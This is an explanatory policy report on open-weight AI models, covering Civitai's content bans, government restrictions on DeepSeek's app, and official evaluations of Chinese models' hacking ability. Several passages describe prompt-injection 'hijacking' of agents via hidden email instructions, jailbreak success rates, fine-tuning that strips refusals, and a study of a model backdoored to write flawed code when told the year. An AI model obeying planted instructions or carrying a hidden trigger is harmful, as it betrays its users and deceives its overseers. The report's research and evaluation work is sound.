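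Civitai changed its rules after pressure from card companies. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users from earning money on images of real people and made those images harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking card payments on 23 May. Civitai then banned all models made to depict real people, citing both payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a rival hub, Tensor.Art, announced similar limits, which it called temporary.

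Users had started saving copies before the ban took effect. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of the models harder to find, though it could not destroy them.

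Card companies can change a hub's rules faster than a legislature can, but they are not accountable to voters and need not explain how they decide what to allow. They also have little influence over a site that earns its money without card payments.

### What makes a developer trustworthy

A hub can scan a file for malware, but the scan will not reveal whether the model gives biased answers or can help someone build a weapon. Users have to rely on the developer's tests and on what it publishes about them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that developers:

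- set limits on acceptable risk in advance and decide against those limits whether to go ahead
- have testers attack the model to look for dangerous abilities
- release it in stages
- publish documents that describe the model, its risks and the reasons for the safeguards chosen, while keeping sensitive security details for auditors.

In 2025, several Chinese developers published documentation only after releasing model weights, according to dates collected by Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 came out two weeks after the weights, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, which included a safety section, came out two and a half weeks after. DeepSeek described R1 within two days, but its 12-page safety report came later, with a peer-reviewed version of the paper. A late report can still help a company decide whether to use a model, but it doesn't give outsiders a chance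 to object before the weights are public. Z.ai addressed this problem in 2026 with a staged release of GLM-5.3 that let security partners test the model first.

There is little direct evidence that any of these practices makes people trust a developer more. In the closest study, from 2024, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, on Hugging Face. They found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, test results and environmental impact. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with poor cards or none, and downloads rose somewhat afterwards. This suggests that documentation attracts users, but a fuller page may just be easier to find in a search, and the researchers did not ask anyone whether they trusted the developer.

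Documents written by the developer may also do little to reassure people. In Slovic's nuclear experiment, a local board's power to shut the plant down reassured people, but nobody can shut down a published model. The nearest equivalent would be outside testers who could delay a release.

### Why governments banned DeepSeek's app

The clearest test of trust in a country of origin came in early 2025, when several governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks of it becoming popular around the world.

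| Date in 2025 | Government | What it restricted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | DeepSeek's handling of all Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it kept them |
| 31 January | Taiwan | Use by government agencies | Leaks and transfers of data abroad |
| 4 February | Australia | All government systems and devices | Data collection and exposure to orders from a foreign government |
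| February | South Korea | Use in several ministries, then new downloads of the app until late April | Doubts about how it handled personal data |
| 10 February | New York State | Government devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| July | Czech Republic | Use in public administration | Possible access to data by the Chinese authorities |

DeepSeek had made matters worse by telling the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator later found that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without consent. These complaints about the app were well founded, and nearly all the reasons in the table concern data that reaches DeepSeek.

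Those reasons do not apply when R1's weights run on a computer that never contacts DeepSeek. The Czech cybersecurity agency recognised this and exempted DeepSeek's open models if people ran them locally, without connecting to the company's servers. Microsoft made a similar distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app. At the time, Microsoft was renting R1 to customers on its own servers.

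DeepSeek is the name of a company, its app and its models, so a headline like "Italy bans DeepSeek" could refer to any of the three. Anyone who took it to mean the models would have blamed open release for a problem with the app.

Governments worry about the app because of Chinese law. In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's China committee wrote to Airbnb as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The letter cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The letter applies this concern only to companies that use a model over the internet instead of running it themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many users access models this way, including customers in Africa who use DeepSeek's models through Huawei's cloud service.

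### Risks that remain when the weights run locally

Some concerns do carry over to a local copy, because they come from the model's training. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

Censorship is the best-established concern about Chinese models. China's rules for public AI services require their output to reflect "socialist core values", and DeepSeek's models avoid or slant answers on subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Further training can change this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered such questions, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that several investigations found the restrictions fairly easy to remove. But a slight bias, in an account of Taiwan's history for example, might survive retraining because it is harder to notice than a refusal.

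Weak safeguards also carry over. The security company Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, using an automated method to get around refusals, and the model blocked none of them. The House letter cites this as evidence that Chinese models are unsafe, but the weakness is not limited to them. Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed 96 per cent of the time in the same test, which the letter does not mention.

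In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of code written by DeepSeek's R1, running the model's original weights on its own machines. About 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws, rising to 27 per cent when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of political training than a deliberate trap. The direct danger to American programmers is small, because few of them mention Tibet in their requests. The result matters more as a warning that training can affect a model in ways nobody thought to check.

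The committees wrote that Alibaba's Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because it is subject to the same Chinese rules. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on tests of a different company's model. Two developers can follow the same rule with different training data and get different side effects. Researchers could repeat CrowdStrike's method on Qwen to check whether it has the same vulnerabilities.

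The most alarming possibility is that a developer or government has deliberately planted hidden behaviour in a model, but this also has the least evidence behind it. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. Such backdoors are technically possible, however. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Barrett and colleagues also warn that backdoors may be impossible to remove.

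The Chinese state has influence over the country's developers. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives face travel restrictions. But a backdoor in public weights would be in every copy, where foreign researchers could look for it for years, and its discovery could ruin the market for Chinese models. A backdoor in a closed service would be easier to hide and to remove. Open release may therefore make deliberate sabotage less tempting, though this would do little to reassure a company that runs a power grid.

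### Why American companies use Chinese models anyway

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company uses Qwen in customer service because it is "fast and cheap". According to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is moving to Chinese models to save money. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told the AP that more than 90 per cent of people do not need the best American models. He compared paying a few cents for a million tokens (the word fragments in which companies price AI) with paying $30 to $50.

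The price difference matters most for AI agents, which produce a lot of text as they work through a task. Suppose a company's agents write 500 million tokens a month. The bill is $15,000 at $30 per million tokens, and $250 at 50 cents. A slightly worse but cheaper model can still be the sensible choice, especially for routine work like answering questions about bookings.

Companies also value being able to change the model. Alibaba had limited the largest version of Qwen2.5 to research, but in 2025 it released Qwen3 under a licence that lets businesses modify and resell it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by September 2025, 63 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones. They add that many business users are not put off by possible censorship. Uses such as customer service rarely involve censored subjects like Tiananmen Square.

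Some of this adoption still raises the data problem. The app for Moonshot's Kimi models had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after Kimi K3 came out, including about 86,000 in the United States, according to estimates cited by ABC News. These people downloaded an app, not the weights, so what they typed went to Moonshot. Governments had banned DeepSeek's app over the same concern a year and a half earlier, but American demand for the Kimi app more than quadrupled in a week.

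### Actions and opinions as measures of trust

Economists often prefer to judge people by what they do rather than by their survey answers, because a bad purchase costs them money. By that standard, Americans trust Chinese models more than polls suggest, but someone may also use a model they distrust, either for work that isn't sensitive or because the alternative costs sixty times as much. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so it does not have to trust Alibaba with its customers' data.

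A better measure would be how much people pay to avoid relying on a party they distrust. The same open-weight model is often available both from its Chinese developer and from American hosts. If the developer charges $1 per million tokens and an American host charges $1.40, a company that uses 500 million tokens a month pays $200 extra to use the American host. This suggests how much the company will pay to keep its data out of China, but it isn't evidence about fear of censorship or backdoors, because the weights are identical. Records from marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where customers can choose between hosts, could show how many make this choice. Researchers would need to allow for differences in speed and reliability, and for companies whose lawyers made the decision.

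People's actions are a good guide to whether they think a model is safe enough for themselves, but not to whether the public accepts open release. Usage figures do not include a woman whose photograph a stranger alters with one of the Civitai models, and a survey may be the only record of her opinion.

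## How governments test whether open models are dangerous

A company can decide whether a model is safe enough for its own work, but officials must consider people who never chose to use it. The American and British governments have looked for their own evidence, first by collecting studies and opinions and later by testing models.

### The 2024 NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of powerful AI models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, handled the report. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300, including one in which Chilson and Whitehair argued for treating weights like open-source software.

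NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July. It took the marginal-risk approach, comparing open release with closed models and with other technology such as search engines. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights, and also too weak to show that restrictions would never make sense. It advised the government to leave open release alone for the time being and monitor it in three steps:

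1. Collect evidence by supporting research and testing leading models.
2. Compare the evidence with thresholds for unacceptable risk.
3. Act if a model crosses a threshold, for example by restricting access to its weights.

This was a sensible plan, but NTIA put off setting the thresholds. Zhang notes that NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both count limits on open release among the strongest safeguards, yet neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use them. The executive order's definition of a powerful model was also awkward because it started at tens of billions of weights, while the original Stable Diffusion had about one billion. NTIA discussed faked sexual images anyway, but a government that monitored only the largest models would miss many of the tools people use to make such images.

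President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Official testing continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for an institute that the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department's standards agency.

### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three open-weight DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* gives the main security results, which came from two kinds of attack.

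In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email telling the agent to leak a password. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request to get around the model's refusals. The DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of such requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

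The risk of hijacking is a good reason for a company not to build an agent on DeepSeek. The jailbreak figure matters less for open release than it seems, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals without a jailbreak. Even if every jailbreak attempt had failed, officials would have learned little about what a determined downloader could do.

Later Chinese models did not all share these weaknesses. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive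 biology questions more often than the American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open-weight models as far behind on safety, which fits the exploit and biology results better than the other results.

The same assessment shows why officials shouldn't rely on developers' own scores. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private so that developers couldn't train on it, they scored 42 and 61, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

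### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, but neither body had the power to stop the release.

They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points at each stage, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

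| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws it used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source of the American average on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 also took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Small differences on ExploitBench mean little, since CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent two weeks earlier. The testers ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.

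The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately left a way through. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

The comparison is also limited because the American models ran with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers the results and suggests that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may help explain the gap. If so, safeguards on American models may also hold back open-weight models, because their developers would have few exploits to train on if the American models refused to write them.

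Switching off the safeguards makes sense for comparing the models' underlying skill, but it is less useful for estimating marginal risk. The public versions of the American models have filters, while Kimi K3 attempted every attack the testers gave it. A criminal might get more help from a weaker model that carries out requests than from a stronger one that blocks them. The assessment gives no scores for the American models with their safeguards on, so it doesn't show which would be more useful to an attacker.

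### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model that scored about the same and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The headline range of four to seven months comes from these results, and is down from six to ten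 months for most of 2025.

That range applies only to the best open-weight model. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI also considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. When a model gets stuck, testers can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

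At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Other estimates vary with the tests and models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek's model when it measured general ability. The research group Epoch AI calculates an average lag for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, covers only hacking.

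| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available | General | 4 months on average |

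All of these figures depend on when companies release their models. If a closed developer holds a model back for two months of safety testing, the measured lag shrinks by two months even though the technology hasn't changed. The figures also leave out models that closed developers use only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The newest official result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Moonshot's latest model with a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot launched its model in October and released the weights in November, a lag of four months to the launch or five to the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has roughly held while the hacking ability available to anyone has risen.

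*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi took over the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Neither model succeeded on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had.

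### What developers test before release

OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss remains the best-known attempt to test an open-weight model as an attacker might use it. Eric Wallace and colleagues called their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one copy on biology problems with access to a web browser and another on hacking contests. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" level of danger.

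The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall in both fields. In biology it did slightly better than the other open-weight models, which explains why accounts of the added danger differ. OpenAI published the weights. Outside experts had reviewed the method, but OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the tests, ran them and judged the results.

Meta followed similar reasoning with a model for writing and analysing code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta tested the model for catastrophic risks before release. Meta found none beyond those "present in the current AI ecosystem", and gave this as its reason for publishing the weights. The argument is reasonable for one model, but it does not account for small risks building up over many releases.

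Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Two months later, AISI tested the model and found that it was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks. Without the cut, the model might have been even better at hacking. To find out, someone would have to test versions with and without the hacking data, which only Moonshot can arrange.

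### The November 2026 framework

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. Tse and colleagues, who wrote it, want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from it. Most risk management assumes that a developer keeps control of its model after release.

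They ask developers to consider where people might run the model, who might misuse it and what it could do after tampering. Developers then weigh these against society's ability to cope, including its computer security and its checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The answer puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
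- **Yellow.** The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red.** The developer should suspend the release.

An open-weight model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its safeguards are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for erasing dangerous knowledge. Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data works much better, but someone can still feed the missing information to the model through a search tool.

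The framework has no formula for combining these considerations, and Tse and colleagues accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. Another problem is that models well below the best closed ones need only light checks, and that threshold rises as closed models improve. A model that can take over a small company's network could eventually qualify for light checks just because closed models can do far more. The framework's fixed red lines guard against this only if developers test for older kinds of danger as thoroughly as new ones.

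### From test scores to harm

No official test of these models measured harm to a real victim. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, under the title *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). According to the report, DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. Like gpt-oss's score on laboratory questions, this is weak evidence of whether the model would help anyone start an outbreak.

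Zhang argues that testers often fail to specify the attacker, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that saves a state hacking unit an afternoon might get the same benchmark score as one that lets a beginner attack a hospital, but the second would add far more risk. Trials that compare novices with and without the model come closer to measuring the added risk. These trials are slow and expensive, and the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi instead measured what the models could do alone.

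Officials have good reasons to test ability anyway. If they waited for victims, the weights would already be public. A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks when attempts are cheap. If a model takes over one in ten weakly defended networks, an attacker who tries 20 of them has a chance of

*1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88*

or 88 per cent of getting into at least one. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The same sum would be misleading for a well-defended bank, where an early failure might alert the security team and end the attempt.

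A poor score does not prove that a model is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its closed Opus 4.6 model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be impossible with current methods.

### Testing altered copies

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place and called the safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights could get the model to do more, so critics can fairly object that officials tested the wrong version.

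The objection is weaker for tests of hacking ability than for tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost never refused to attack, so removing their refusals would barely change their hacking scores. Further training on hacking, or better software around the model, could still raise those scores. AISI did not make a special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and thinks it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

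Governments could copy OpenAI's method and train their own dangerous versions of a model in a secure laboratory. Tse and colleagues consider this a necessary step before open release. The test would give a better estimate of the worst case but not a firm upper limit, because people would keep finding ways to improve the model after testing ended. Testers could repeat the test every few months to see whether released weights had become more dangerous, though by then they could only warn people.

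### Which countries' models officials test

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. One test measured how often models repeated misleading claims that favor the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI ran no matching test for claims that favor the American government, so a Chinese model was likely to score worse.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of test. CADE reports that CAISI found American models about a third cheaper than DeepSeek's for similar work. Less than a year later, AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models always solved. Both findings can be right because the models and tasks differed, but either one alone would give a false idea of what Chinese models cost.

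Government testers focus on Chinese models partly because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they seemed the most capable at hacking. CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3 was well behind American models. Whatever use politicians made of that result, anyone can check part of it because ExploitBench is public.

The pressure to single out Chinese models may grow. In the report that Huxiu published, CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The Chinese editor's introduction objects that such talk of threats ultimately serves to lobby Washington to suppress China. The deadline would also be tight. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the model, and the narrower Kimi K3 test took a week. In 72 hours, testers could run automated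 benchmarks but would have little time to train and test altered versions of a model.

The House Homeland Security Committee has the opposite worry, that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security. That may be true, but any developer's model can have hidden flaws. The fairest response to both complaints would be to run the same tests on every leading open-weight model, including American ones such as Reflection AI's Beam, and publish the results together.

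### Whether a few months is enough

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good open-weight model. How much this helps depends on when defenders get access and how fast they can fix the flaws.

Suppose a powerful closed model comes out in January and an open-weight equivalent follows four months later, in May. A bank that gets access to the closed model in February and needs two months for repairs will finish in April, a month before the open release. A hospital that gets access in March and needs six months to update its equipment will be exposed from May to September.

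Closed models can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, partly so that they could secure their software first. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within about a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, completing "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos. GPT-5.5 was also closed, so it reduced the defenders' head start less than publishing the weights would have.

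Defenders can run open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2. A small firm without access to the best closed models may have to wait for an open-weight one before it can start looking for flaws in its own systems. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If they match the new OpenAI models, anyone could download a model able to take over AISI's hardest simulated network.

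## How perceived danger becomes policy in the United States

American officials had test results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights, but they had no procedure for acting on them. Whether a danger leads to a rule depends on politics as well as evidence. The political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland wrote the best-known accounts of how perceived dangers lead to policy.

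### How problems reach the agenda

Kingdon interviewed American health and transport officials for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. Politics shifts with elections, staff changes, lobbying and the public mood. A new policy becomes likely when all three briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody usually has to attach an existing proposal to the current problem, so the resulting policy may serve the proposal's backers more than it addresses the problem.

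In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to worse harm to come, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the accident. The law's ideas were old, but the spill made them much harder to block.

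In hindsight, one can find a policy window behind almost any new law. Open weights are a better test of explanations of this kind than most subjects, because several times officials had both alarming events and finished proposals but still did not restrict publication.

### From the LLaMA leak to the 2025 action plan

The first official reaction to the LLaMA leak was a June 2023 letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. That September, the two senators proposed requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence, which could have limited open release. Congress did not pass the proposal.

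President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered open weights in one short section. It noted that publishing weights could bring large benefits for innovation as well as security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, and it called for a study of the subject. The order also required companies training the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights from theft, but it did not forbid them to publish the weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study and advised the government to keep the option of restricting open weights but not to use it yet.

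California came closer to a binding limit. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as an attack that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. They would also have had to be able to shut their models down. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so Wiener amended the bill to require a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled. Another amendment made anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. Opponents, including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, still feared that the original developer would be held responsible for cheaper modifications made by others.

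Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The argument about open release may have influenced him, but he did not rely on it in the message.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, and in July it published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open release. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists support for open-source AI alongside evaluation of foreign models. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish, and the administration valued American open models partly because they could become standards around the world. The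 success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model six months earlier had alarmed Washington and made that goal more urgent, and the administration responded publicly by encouraging Americans to release more models openly.

### Four measures that officials dropped

In private, some officials wanted to go further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published soon after Kimi K3 came out and based on anonymous sources close to the administration, describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025 and abandoned. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology, and later official documents suggest that none of the four had taken effect in its original form by October 2026.

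| Measure considered in 2025 | How it would have worked | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American firms would need a licence to supply the listed Chinese AI developers | No new listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Security advisory | Security agencies would warn companies about Chinese AI developers | A narrower advisory, about distillation, came out in September |
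| Order on hosting | Companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability | Not issued |
| Supply-chain rule | The Commerce Department would use its powers over foreign technology against Chinese open-weight models | Not issued |

According to Axios, officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation blocked all four. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, which relays reporting by Reuters, gives a different reason for the first. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Both reasons may have mattered, but a diplomatic delay could end with the next dispute, while a belief in open innovation would probably last longer.

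The Entity List would also have done less than its supporters hoped. It mainly controls what American firms supply to a listed company, not what they download from it, although Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face used the company's GLM 5.2 to investigate its own breach. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which keeps the list, downloaded the model's weights to test them. A listing might deter companies from paid services or joint projects, but the weights would remain available.

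### The order against Claude Fable 5

The toughest American action against particular models in 2026 targeted closed ones. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

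The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic called it disproportionate because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed and wrote that the order took the best models away from defenders. Fable was evidently back in use by mid-July, when Hugging Face's staff tried it during their investigation.

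The order shows how quickly the government can act when a model is closed and its developer is American. A single letter to one company ended access to the models worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have stopped further official downloads, but every existing copy would have kept working.

The order also helped Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, which launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent. The best closed models still did much better than open-weight ones on official hacking tests in July, so Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far when it argues that freely available models are now good enough at hacking to make limits on closed ones pointless. But restrictions on a closed model do achieve less when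 open-weight models catch up sooner.

### Kimi K3 reopens the argument

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the model compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. The episode is close to Kingdon's account, since the proposals already existed, Kimi K3 gave their supporters a problem to attach them to, and some of the people who had blocked them were gone. Axios reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an important voice in these debates, had left and that officials focused on national security had gained influence.

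Kimi K3 fits Birkland's definition less well. Its launch was sudden and everyone learned of it at once, but it hurt nobody. Its effect was similar to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led to a surge of American spending on science, because both were evidence that a rival was catching up.

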